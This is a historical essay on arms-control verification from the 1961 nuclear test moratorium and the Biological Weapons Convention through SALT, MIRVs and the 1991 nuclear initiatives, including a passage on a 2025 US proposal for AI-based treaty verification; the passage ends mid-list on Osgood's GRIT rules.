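| 3 September | Kennedy and Macmillan offer a ban on atmospheric tests | 2 |
| 5 September | Kennedy orders underground tests | 4 |
| 15 September | First American underground test | 14 |
| 2 November | Kennedy announces preparations for atmospheric tests | 62 |
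| 2 March 1962 | Kennedy announces an atmospheric series for late April | 182 |
| 25 April | American atmospheric series begins | 236 |

Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to let the Soviet Union take the blame for a while. Stevenson (1961), in *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations (Stevenson)*, advised giving neutral countries a day or two to react and then going to the Security Council. Edward Murrow, who ran the government's information agency, also saw an advantage in waiting, writing that "Time continues to work for us" in *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency (Murrow)*.

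Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that required no inspectors, because each country could detect such tests with its own equipment. At Geneva, the Soviet delegate responded by reading his government's 30 August statement aloud again. After a third Soviet test, Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume. He told Stevenson afterwards that the Soviets "had spit in our eye three times."

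Kennedy wanted the first American shot to be bigger than the first Soviet one, but Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, could not arrange a large test in time. The shot on 15 September yielded 2.6 kilotons. The United States had little experience with underground testing. In December, scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory were still complaining about their "ignorance" of the subject at the time the moratorium ended, according to another document held by ICAAD.

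The atmospheric series took much longer to begin. According to ICAAD's records, officials first planned to start on 1 March, then on 1 April, and finally started on 25 April. Lack of preparation was only part of the reason. Kennedy was undecided, and he wanted to use Christmas Island, which Britain controlled. Macmillan did not think the United States had to respond in kind, and he agreed only after asking for a new disarmament proposal to accompany the tests, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

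The Americans knew about the first Soviet test almost at once, but took nearly eight months to respond with atmospheric tests of their own. By then the Soviet Union had finished its series and had already had months to study the results. A slow response can therefore benefit the side that breaks an agreement, as slow detection does.

Kennedy resumed testing in response to the Soviet tests but did not try to match their size. The American series involved over 30 explosions and ran until early November 1962. Their combined yield was about 40 megatons, less than that of the one bomb the Soviet Union tested on 30 October 1961.

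American weapons planners were less restrained about big bombs. While the government denounced the giant Soviet bomb as pointless terrorism, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its laboratories what it would take to build a 100-megaton bomb. Seaborg told Kennedy that one could be in the stockpile within six months to a year if it had the highest priority. Scientists at the Livermore laboratory suggested reconsidering yields of up to 1,000 megatons. In March 1963 the Defense Department responded to the Soviet propaganda stunt by setting a formal requirement for the most powerful bomb a B-52 could carry, but the United States never built it.

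### What Kennedy's advisers argued

The military case for resuming tests was weaker than the public case. Before the Soviet announcement, a panel led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky reported that a ban would hurt American weapons development in the long run but was "not critical" in the short run. Even the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted a "reasonable delay", though they feared that the Soviet Union might suddenly reveal a serious new weapon.

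In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, written that autumn, Kennedy's science adviser still saw no "critical requirements" for testing in the atmosphere, despite the Soviet series. Nearly all the proposed tests would take some time to prepare anyway. The Joint Chiefs and the Atomic Energy Commission disagreed with him, and Dean Rusk, now Secretary of State, thought the nation's security depended on atmospheric tests.

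By December American and British experts had concluded that the United States was still ahead overall, but that the Soviet Union could overtake it in two or three years if the Americans did not test in the atmosphere. They worried most about missile defence. Nobody knew enough about how high-altitude explosions would affect radar, so another Soviet test series might reveal something that the United States could not counter.

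A White House brief from early 1962, published by the Office of the Historian, gives the most candid account of the reasons for resuming tests. Kennedy's staff conceded that no single test could justify the decision. They thought the case was weakest for tests to confirm that existing warheads worked, but noted that without such tests the generals would probably ask for twice as many weapons. Their main argument was that the United States could not keep holding back while the Soviet Union was free to prepare another surprise.

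Kennedy's staff had considered preparing to test and then waiting, and many of their experts thought a standstill would be technically safe. But William Penney, who led British weapons research, had warned that good scientists in an open society would not stay focused on experiments that might never happen. The Soviet Union could keep its teams working in secret and choose when to test. In his March address, Kennedy called a permanent state of readiness "impossible of execution" and promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

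Concern for prestige was an argument both for and against testing. Arthur Schlesinger, another adviser, thought that holding back might make the United States look weak and that testing might make the arms race look out of control. Stevenson expected restraint to win over neutral countries. The White House brief relied on experts who thought that Soviet leaders would read restraint as weakness, and Kennedy repeated the point on television. In the same address he denied testing for "political or psychological reasons", which is hard to reconcile with what he had told Stevenson in September.

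Kennedy's staff also considered domestic politics, warning that a second Soviet surprise would shake public confidence and strengthen "the Goldwaters and the Walkers", meaning hard-line conservatives. Kennedy also worried about how the public would react to American tests. When he approved the Pacific series, he asked whether anyone would be able to photograph a mushroom cloud from a test planned for Nevada.

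The experts' assessment suggests that the United States lost time and some knowledge of large weapons and missile defence because it was not ready to resume testing, but that it kept its overall lead. In July 1962 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told Kennedy that even a complete test ban would probably favour the United States because it was still ahead.

### The quarrel over inspections

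Neither side had given up on a treaty, but each rejected the other's offer when it had tests of its own to run. In September 1961 the Soviet Union had just begun its series and refused to stop testing in the atmosphere. In November, after finishing the series, it proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, with an indefinite halt to underground tests and no inspections. The Americans had not yet begun their own series, and their negotiator, Arthur Dean, told the Geneva conference that there was no chance of "any pre-treaty commitment" to refrain from testing, according to another of the Office of the Historian's editorial notes.

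In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a choice of two treaties. One would ban all tests and require inspections. The other would ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, with no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both.

Two months later the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war. Kennedy and Khrushchev both mentioned arms control in the messages that ended it. In December Khrushchev again accepted inspections on Soviet soil, but the two sides now disagreed about how many to allow each year.

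| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, with disputes over who controlled them |
| Late 1961 | Inspections essential | None |
| Winter 1962–63 | 8 to 10, with 5 as a private fallback | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Inspections essential for a complete ban | None |

A misunderstanding made matters worse. Khrushchev believed Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and his aide supported his account. Khrushchev felt he had accepted an American offer that the Americans then withdrew.

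Burr and Montford doubt that agreement on a number of inspections would have been enough, even though the gap between three and five looks small. The two sides had not agreed on how an inspection would work, and conservatives in the Senate were already attacking the American position as too soft. The two sides also disagreed about the purpose of inspections. Kennedy (1962), in *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection*, described them as a way to find out whether a tremor was an earthquake or an explosion, whereas Khrushchev called them spying.

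Khrushchev had some reason to keep inspectors out, since a weak country may want to hide its weakness even if it means to comply with a test ban. Eisenhower had hoped that inspections would get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev admitted in his memoirs that they might have found "that we were in a relatively weak position".

### Kennedy's pledge and the treaty

In January 1963 Kennedy postponed underground tests in Nevada during talks. He said in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) that he had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium". The talks failed over the number of inspections.

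On 10 June, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained, and announced new talks in Moscow. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt, and on 2 July he proposed a ban that left out underground tests.

Fifteen months after promising never to offer another uninspected moratorium, Kennedy offered one that avoided most of the risks of the first. It covered only atmospheric tests, which the United States could detect with its own remote sensors, known as national technical means. The United States had also completed its Pacific test series, and its laboratories could continue testing underground.

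When the Moscow talks opened on 15 July, Khrushchev refused all inspections. The negotiators turned to the limited treaty that the West had drafted the previous August. Washington gave up a clause allowing peaceful explosions, and Moscow accepted one that let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

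Underground tests stayed legal because the two sides could not agree on how to check them. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, an official history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, explains that the United States believed seismic signals alone could not identify a significant number of underground events. The Soviet Union claimed that each country's own equipment was good enough. The American military also wanted to keep testing. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the government ran an "aggressive" underground programme, maintained its weapons laboratories, stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests and improved its monitoring of other countries.

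To meet the third condition, the United States kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready until 1993, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion. In 1962, Kennedy had called that kind of readiness impossible. Readiness was presumably easier to sustain when the same laboratories had real tests to run underground.

The two superpowers had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, they and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere, but the superpowers exploded hundreds more devices underground. France and China never signed. France conducted 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific by the mid-1970s, and China conducted 23 between 1964 and 1980. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, judged that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive.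 The treaty also hindered the development of giant bombs, which were too big to test underground at full power.

### Did the moratorium fail?

Kennedy concluded from the events of 1961 that an unverified moratorium leaves a country open to surprise. He argued that the Soviet Union had prepared in secret while its diplomats negotiated, and that an open society could not do the same. The record supports both points. It is less clear that the surprise did lasting harm, since his own experts thought the United States was still ahead afterwards.

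The inspections that the Americans wanted at Geneva would not have prevented the Soviet resumption of testing either. They were meant to detect small underground explosions, but the Soviet Union announced its tests and held most of them in the atmosphere. Preventing a repeat would have required monitoring preparations for tests. Kennedy's staff recognized this in early 1962 and suggested surveillance of a few test sites and limited access to a few laboratories. The 1963 treaty provided for neither, and the United States relied instead on being ready to respond.

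The moratorium can be read more favorably as preparing the way for the 1963 test ban treaty, although the Geneva talks that began alongside it could have continued without a halt in testing. Eisenhower first proposed an atmospheric ban at those talks in April 1959, and a dispute over how to tell underground tests from earthquakes led the United States to fund better seismic research. The moratorium also kept three nuclear powers from testing for almost three years. But the Soviet Union rejected an atmospheric ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962. It changed its position after the Cuban missile crisis, during a bitter split with China, and after both superpowers had completed large test series.

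Kennedy's staff had predicted that Moscow would accept limits only once it saw that the West would not hold back while the Soviet Union tested. What followed fits their prediction, but it fits the other explanations equally well. The moratorium probably helped by giving the negotiators a draft they could sign within days when their leaders were ready, but the ban that lasted was the narrower one, on tests that each side could detect from its own territory.

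## The ban on biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

Air samplers and seismometers can detect a nuclear test from another continent, but no remote sensor can identify what a laboratory is growing. Governments nevertheless banned biological weapons in 1972 without providing for inspections. Within about two years of signing the ban, the Soviet Union had set up a large new organisation to develop such weapons.

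### Nixon's renunciation

The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War, but by 1969 the government had not reviewed its policy on them for more than 15 years. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, recommended an immediate review that spring, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a collection of declassified records. The Army was already under pressure because thousands of sheep had died near its nerve gas test site in Utah in 1968, and American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn criticism abroad.

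The review took six months and found no compelling military advantage in biological weapons. They act slowly, and nobody can reliably predict how far an epidemic will spread. The United States could also deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Germ weapons might appeal to poorer countries as a cheap substitute for the nuclear weapons they lacked, so Washington had good reason to make the field look useless and disreputable.

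On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) he cited the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and backed a British draft treaty. His speechwriter William Safire recalled a blunter explanation: "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Three months after the announcement, Nixon extended the ban to toxins, poisons that living things make.

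The Army destroyed its stocks for use against people in 1971 and 1972, and those for use against crops by early 1973. It handed part of Fort Detrick, its main germ weapons laboratory, to cancer researchers. But CIA officers broke this one-sided promise by keeping a small quantity of toxin against the president's order, and nobody outside the agency found out until a Senate committee investigated in 1975.

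### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975, with the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain among its first members. Each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. The ban also covers weapons and equipment for delivering them, and parties may not help anyone else obtain such weapons. Parties had nine months to destroy what they held or turn it to peaceful use.

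Whether the treaty bans a material therefore depends on what the material is for. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that it keeps the treaty up to date, because the ban automatically covers germs that nobody has discovered yet. It also means that an inspector has to judge a material's purpose.

The treaty provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union had long opposed inspections on its territory, and Western governments doubted inspectors would find much. Britain had wanted the United Nations to investigate alleged attacks. The final text instead let a party complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. No country used that procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons programme, and the Council rejected its call for an investigation.

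The Americans could easily accept these terms because they had already given up the weapons. They had nothing more to give up under the treaty, and it might restrain others. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the result as essentially "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

### Biopreparat

Soviet work on biological weapons began in the 1920s. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biologist, persuaded the leadership that Soviet science had fallen behind in genetics and that a weapons programme was the way to catch up. In 1973 and 1974 the government created Biopreparat, which officials presented as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat did make some of these products, but it also developed weapons for the military and used its civilian role to explain its laboratories, purchases and staff.

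Most of what outsiders know about the size of the Soviet programme comes from defectors. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, left for the United States in 1992. His memoir *Biohazard* (1999) put Biopreparat's workforce at more than 30,000 and that of the whole programme at about 60,000. These figures come from one man, who had a motive to exaggerate because he was selling a book. But *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), for which the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed other former participants, also describes a huge network, with military, agricultural and public health institutes working alongside Biopreparat.

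The first senior defector was Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes in Leningrad and went over to the British in October 1989. He told them the programme was about ten times as big as Western intelligence had thought. Britain and the United States raised this privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. According to Alibek, he and his colleagues had spent months preparing cover stories and planned to use up the visitors' time with long lunches and speeches. The visitors left convinced they had seen parts of an offensive programme, but their hosts admitted nothing.

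Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, admitted to President Bush in early 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed. In April he issued a decree banning any work that broke the treaty.

The detection lag was more than 14 years, counting from the treaty's entry into force to Pasechnik's defection, and it could have lasted longer if he had not defected. In the repeated game described earlier, with the same payoffs and one-year rounds, a lag of 14 rounds would require a δ of at least 0.95, so only a very patient government would keep its word.

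When the United States learned of the Soviet programme, it did not resume making biological weapons, even though Kennedy had resumed nuclear testing in 1961. This was probably because Nixon's review had found that the country did not need biological weapons even if its rival had them. The case fits Jervis's point about states that would remain safe even if they were cheated, though here the safety came from the American nuclear arsenal.

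### Did Moscow believe the Americans?

Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a trick to hide a continuing American programme. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found the old weapons buildings abandoned or converted. He says his superiors still wanted a report that accused the United States of cheating.

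Alibek's account is good evidence about the people who worked in the programme but weaker evidence about those who ordered it, because he joined in 1975, after the big decisions. He repeated what he had been told by officers whose careers depended on an American threat.

The Americans may have fed Soviet suspicions themselves. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that US intelligence had used a double agent to convince Moscow that a secret American germ weapons programme was continuing, presumably so that the Soviet Union would waste money on a dead end. If so, the deception contradicted a true presidential announcement. Its effect on the Soviet leadership is unknown, since the military archives that might reveal it remain closed. Ovchinnikov's lobbying would explain much of the Soviet programme's expansion even without the deception.

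One-sided restraint worked badly on either reading. If Soviet leaders disbelieved Nixon, destroying the known stocks failed to reassure them because it could not show that there were no others. This would be a failed stag hunt, and letting Soviet experts into American laboratories in 1972 rather than 1991 might have helped. If they believed him, they were in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma and saw a chance to be the only power with such weapons. American openness would then have confirmed that the United States had none.

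Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons had never depended on how Moscow responded. His own government thought it could do without them, and judged only by that, he lost little. In the 1980s, however, the Reagan administration raised spending on biological *defence* several times over, and Soviet officers who already suspected a hidden American programme could easily have read that as confirmation.

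### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax, a disease that usually affects livestock. American intelligence suspected an accident at the city's military microbiology base, and in March 1980 the US government publicly asked for an explanation. Soviet officials replied that people had eaten contaminated meat.

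The Soviet account was plausible enough to last for over a decade. Anthrax occurred naturally in the region, and the KGB had confiscated hospital records. Cases had also kept appearing for about six weeks, longer than many experts thought a single release into the air could explain. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the Nixon administration to give up germ weapons, investigated in the 1980s and found the account credible. Washington was also accusing the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks in Southeast Asia, citing a "yellow rain" that Meselson and others identified as bee droppings. That apparent false alarm made people less willing to believe the American accusation about the anthrax outbreak, which was true.

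In May 1992 Yeltsin told a Russian newspaper, without giving details, that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city that June, and members returned in 1993. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (*Science*, 1994), Meselson, Guillemin, Hugh-Jones and colleagues tried to find out where the victims had been when they were infected. They started from an official list of the dead, compiled to compensate families, and added hospital lists, gravestones and interviews with survivors and relatives. Two local pathologists had hidden their autopsy notes and samples from the KGB, and these pointed to infection through the lungs.

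The team identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military base to the southern edge of the city. Further along the same line, sheep and cattle had died in six villages, the farthest about 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown along that line on Monday 2 April, two days before the first patients fell ill. If bad meat had caused the outbreak, the location of cases would have depended on where people bought and ate it, and it is hard to see why they would have lined up with the wind.

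It took 13 years to get an admission and 15 to get a published demonstration, which required free access to the city. The study proved only that there had been a leak, which could also have happened at a laboratory testing vaccines. It could not establish what the base had been making or for whom, so the case that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty still rested on what Yeltsin and the defectors had said.

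### Why checking is hard

A biological weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building, whereas building a battleship requires a huge shipyard. The laboratory's equipment may be the same as that in a vaccine factory or a brewery. In *Trump-Xi Summit*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, Nathan Paxton calls biological tools "a near-ideal example of dual-use technology" and argues that their use reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. He thinks intent forms much earlier, in a state's long-term strategy, which laboratory inspectors do not examine.

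Inspecting stockpiles is less useful for verifying a ban on biological weapons than for verifying limits on nuclear warheads. A state can keep a small sample of a biological agent and grow more when it wants to, so an inspector who finds empty storerooms learns little about how soon the state could fill them.

Defensive work makes the problem worse. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), issued on the day of Nixon's announcement, put his policy into a classified order but still allowed research into the offensive side of germ warfare where defenders needed it. The exception is reasonable, since a country can hardly prepare for an attack that it refuses to study. But some experiments in a defensive programme will then look like offensive work, and the government running it will want to keep them secret to avoid revealing its weak points. In September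 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small production plant from commercial parts. Officials called both projects defensive, an explanation that American diplomats would have struggled to accept from Russia.

### The visits of the 1990s

In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to let one another visit their sites. They would start with non-military sites, with access at any time, and later visit military sites on terms they had yet to settle.

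American and British teams went to several former Biopreparat sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams then visited sites in the United States and Britain. The Russians had asked to see plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. One of them, in Indiana, had been an Army germ weapons factory during the Second World War, and Russian officials treated that history as grounds for suspicion. Pfizer was not involved in the dispute and had trade secrets to protect.

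The three governments then failed to agree on rules for military sites, and the visits gradually stopped by the middle of the decade. Western inspectors never entered Russia's main military laboratories, including the one at Sverdlovsk. Yeltsin's admission therefore gave inspectors access only to the civilian half of the programme, and Russia's generals never had to show that they had obeyed his decree. Since 2021 the US government has stated outright that Russia maintains an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

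The reciprocity that made the deal acceptable also weakened it. Each Western request gave Russia the right to make one of its own, which it could use to annoy a drug company as well as to gather information.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

Other members of the treaty were meanwhile trying to add verification for everyone. Government experts examined 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993 and concluded that none would be enough alone, though some combinations might be useful. From 1995 a negotiating group worked on a legally binding protocol. By the spring of 2001 its chairman had a full draft, with three main parts:

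- Countries would declare their most relevant sites, including those for biological defence.
- Inspectors would visit some declared sites, chosen at random, with advance notice.
- A country that suspected a violation could request an investigation.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that amendments could not save it. The United States argued that the visits would be too weak to catch a cheat and would still expose defence secrets and confidential business information. Supporters replied that nobody expected the visits to catch every cheat, but that a cheat would have to lie in its declarations and keep the lie consistent through every visit, with a greater risk of being caught each time.

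The experience of the 1990s supports both the Americans and their opponents on the first point. Trained inspectors visited Biopreparat's laboratories without getting a confession, but they still reached the right conclusion. The objection about secrets is harder to dismiss, though every country with a defence programme or a drug industry could have raised it, and many of them were prepared to sign.

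The group worked by consensus, so the American refusal stopped it. Several delegations wanted to carry on without the United States, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and majority rule would have let them. But a protocol without the Americans would have left out the country with the largest biological defence programme, and others might well have used its absence as an excuse.

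### An AI proposal and the talks of 2026

Verification stayed off the agenda until 2022, when the treaty's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise because the United States had resisted verification for 24 years.

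The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) recounts that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that no plan followed. The United States submitted no working paper when the group met in December. Instead, American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, where Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, listed ways AI might help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. When someone asked how an AI system could be made reliable enough for the job, the speakers avoided the question.

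Some of DiNanno's suggestions could be useful, but software that sorts declarations depends on what governments choose to declare. It would have classified Biopreparat as a pharmaceutical company based on its paperwork. CBW Events' accounts of the group's meetings in February and August 2026 record no American text developing the idea.

Those meetings did make progress on a more modest goal. By February delegates had reached a clear consensus that the treaty's next review conference, in 2027, should create another working group, on compliance and verification. They then argued over what it could discuss. The United States wanted to confine verification to the bans on making and keeping weapons. Others wanted it to cover the whole treaty, including the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes, which matters to countries that have trouble importing equipment. Delegates also disagreed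 about whether every measure had to be legally binding, and in August the United States was still raising questions about the phrase "legally binding".

By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because any country can block the full text, and if it fails, every agreed paragraph lapses. Iran and Russia had raised the most objections in recent sessions. Export controls were still in dispute, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that only five negotiating days remained.

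The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told delegates in a video message that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance. The draft before them would not provide one, but if they adopt it and the review conference agrees, then 55 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty, the new group can start discussing what verification might look like.

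## Nuclear arms cuts with and without inspection, 1972–2026

A missile silo is far easier to check than a germ laboratory because it takes months to dig, it cannot move, and satellites can photograph it. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on this in 1972, when they signed limits on long-range nuclear weapons that they could check without inspectors. In 1991 they promised to withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, with no agreed means of checking. Later treaties let each side's inspectors count warheads at the other's bases. The last of those treaties expired in February 2026.

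### Counting from orbit

Checking compliance from a distance worked only if each side left the other's satellites alone. Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, describe how this restraint developed without any agreement. The Soviet Union had shot down an American spy plane in 1960, but its own first satellite had flown over other countries in 1957, so it could hardly object to American ones. American officials made it known that they did not intend to destroy Soviet satellites, and neither side attacked the other's.

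Satellites also helped the two sides hold back on missile defence. In 1967 President Johnson wrote to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, that he was under pressure to build an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system because the Soviet Union was building one, and suggested that both hold back. The Soviet government refused at first but agreed to talks in 1968, when American satellites showed that work on a new ABM site near Moscow had stopped two-thirds of the way through. President Nixon then kept the American system small while the talks went on.

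Limiting defences removes one reason to build more missiles. A country with a good defence might hope to strike first and shoot down whatever missiles its rival had left to fire back. The rival's cheapest protection is to build more missiles.

The ABM Treaty, signed on 26 May 1972, allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site. A companion agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

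| Launchers allowed by SALT I | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | up to 710 | up to 950 |

The Americans could accept the lower numbers partly because they had more long-range bombers, which the agreement left out. Each side was to check the other with its national technical means, such as satellites and other remote sensors. Neither could interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide what those sensors were meant to detect. A standing commission would hear complaints.

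In 1983 this system detected a violation when American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, about four years after work began. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one further inland might help to guide interceptors. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking spacecraft, and the satellites could not establish its purpose. The dispute lasted another six years, until Soviet officials admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down. It never went into operation. The United States complained throughout but stayed in the treaty.

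### Several warheads under one lid

A silo holding a missile with one warhead looks the same from above as one holding a missile with ten. SALT I counted launchers, so it did not limit MIRVs, the multiple warheads that a single missile can send to separate targets.

The United States first tested MIRVs in 1968 and began deploying them in 1970. Its planners had justified them as a way to swamp Moscow's missile defences. The ABM Treaty largely removed that justification, but the deployments continued. The United States put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each missile in 31 submarines with 16 tubes apiece. Those 1,046 launchers could then carry some 6,600 warheads, without any change to the totals in SALT I.

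The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and was deploying them by about 1975, roughly five years after the United States. Its missiles were bigger, so the technology the United States had invented became a threat to it. The 308 heaviest could carry up to ten warheads each. If an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo, it must use two single-warhead missiles for each silo, but a single missile with ten warheads can destroy five. MIRVs therefore gave the advantage to whoever attacked first, the condition in which Jervis expects arms races to be worst. Henry Kissinger, who had run the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

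In 1970 the United States offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but insisted on inspectors. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment, but not testing. Only the Americans had tested MIRVs, so their offer would have stopped the Soviet Union from catching up. The Soviet offer would have let it catch up, and nobody could have checked the production ban from outside.

Limited checking was only part of the problem in restricting missiles with multiple warheads. Flight tests of these missiles can be observed from a distance because radars can track the separate objects they release, so the SALT II treaty of 1979 counted every missile of a type as having multiple warheads once that type had been tested with them. The Senate never approved the treaty, and by 1979 both sides already had thousands of such warheads. A ban on flight tests might have worked in 1968, but the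 side that was ahead would have had to give up its lead.

Bunn and Holloway omit the long American freeze on missile numbers from their list of restraint measures because the United States was adding warheads throughout.

### The pledges of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical (short-range) nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, and destroy many of them. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with pledges that went further. The two leaders' pledges are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

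| | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 27 September 1991 | 5 October 1991 |
| Ground-based tactical weapons | destroy all | destroy artillery shells, mines and missile warheads |
| Naval tactical weapons | remove from surface ships and attack submarines; destroy some, store the rest | remove from ships and submarines; destroy some, store the rest |
| Long-range forces | take bombers and some missiles off alert | take bombers and about 500 missiles off alert |
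| Expected scale | over 3,000 warheads destroyed, over 1,000 stored | over 10,000 weapons withdrawn |
| Planned completion | 1998 | 2000 |
| Actual completion | 2003 | probably 2006 or 2007 |

START I, the first treaty to cut long-range weapons, had taken nine years to negotiate. Bush and Gorbachev didn't need a treaty this time, because each could order his own forces to act. Both were in a hurry. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and its tactical weapons were scattered across republics that might soon be separate countries. Sokov and Potter report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that a nationalist movement in Azerbaijan tried to seize some. The Soviet army had already begun bringing the weapons home before Bush spoke.

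According to the National Security Archive (2016), which published declassified records of the episode, Bush took up some ideas that Gorbachev had proposed years earlier.

Gorbachev also proposed talks on a binding treaty with verification. The United States was not ready for them, and the Soviet Union dissolved within three months. Boris Yeltsin renewed the promises for Russia in January 1992 and somewhat deepened the cut in air-launched weapons. But no inspectors ever checked the reductions, and the two sides did not exchange figures for how many weapons they had started with.

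Both sides had promised to move some of the weapons to central storage, but they soon disagreed about what that meant. The Americans took it to mean somewhere far from the ships and aircraft that could carry the weapons. The Russians took it to mean any store run by the Defence Ministry department in charge of nuclear weapons, including some at naval bases. In 2007 the general who headed the department said that Russia could put the weapons back on its ships if necessary.

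In the spring of 2004, Russia told other governments that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75% and was almost finished. Six months later, as American officials complained that it had not kept all its promises, its Foreign Ministry described the initiatives as a goodwill gesture and not an obligation. Sokov and Potter think Russia kept destroying weapons anyway and finished two or three years later. In 2018 the ministry declared the initiatives "fully relevant for us today".

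If the Soviet Union had almost 22,000 tactical weapons in 1991, as one unofficial estimate suggests, the 75% figure would leave Russia with about 5,000 in the early 2000s, including retired weapons waiting for destruction. Estimates of those ready for use were about 2,000 at that time and 1,000 by 2012. Sokov and Potter credit the United States and Russia together with cutting at least 25,000 weapons, more than any treaty had achieved. The cuts were very large even if that estimate is off by several thousand. There are still doubts about the remaining weapons and whether Russia could quickly return them to its forces.

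### Osgood's "arms race in reverse"

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed something that looks like a plan for this episode. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* he argued that each side in the Cold War was waiting for the other to concede, and that one of them should break the deadlock by acting first. He called the method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. His rules, as the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reproduced them, require the initiator to:

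1. take small risks at first and larger ones as the rival responds;
2. vary the steps, from science and trade to weapons;
3. keep the rival from predicting what will come next;
4. sincerely mean to reduce tension;
5. announce each step publicly beforehand and invite a response;
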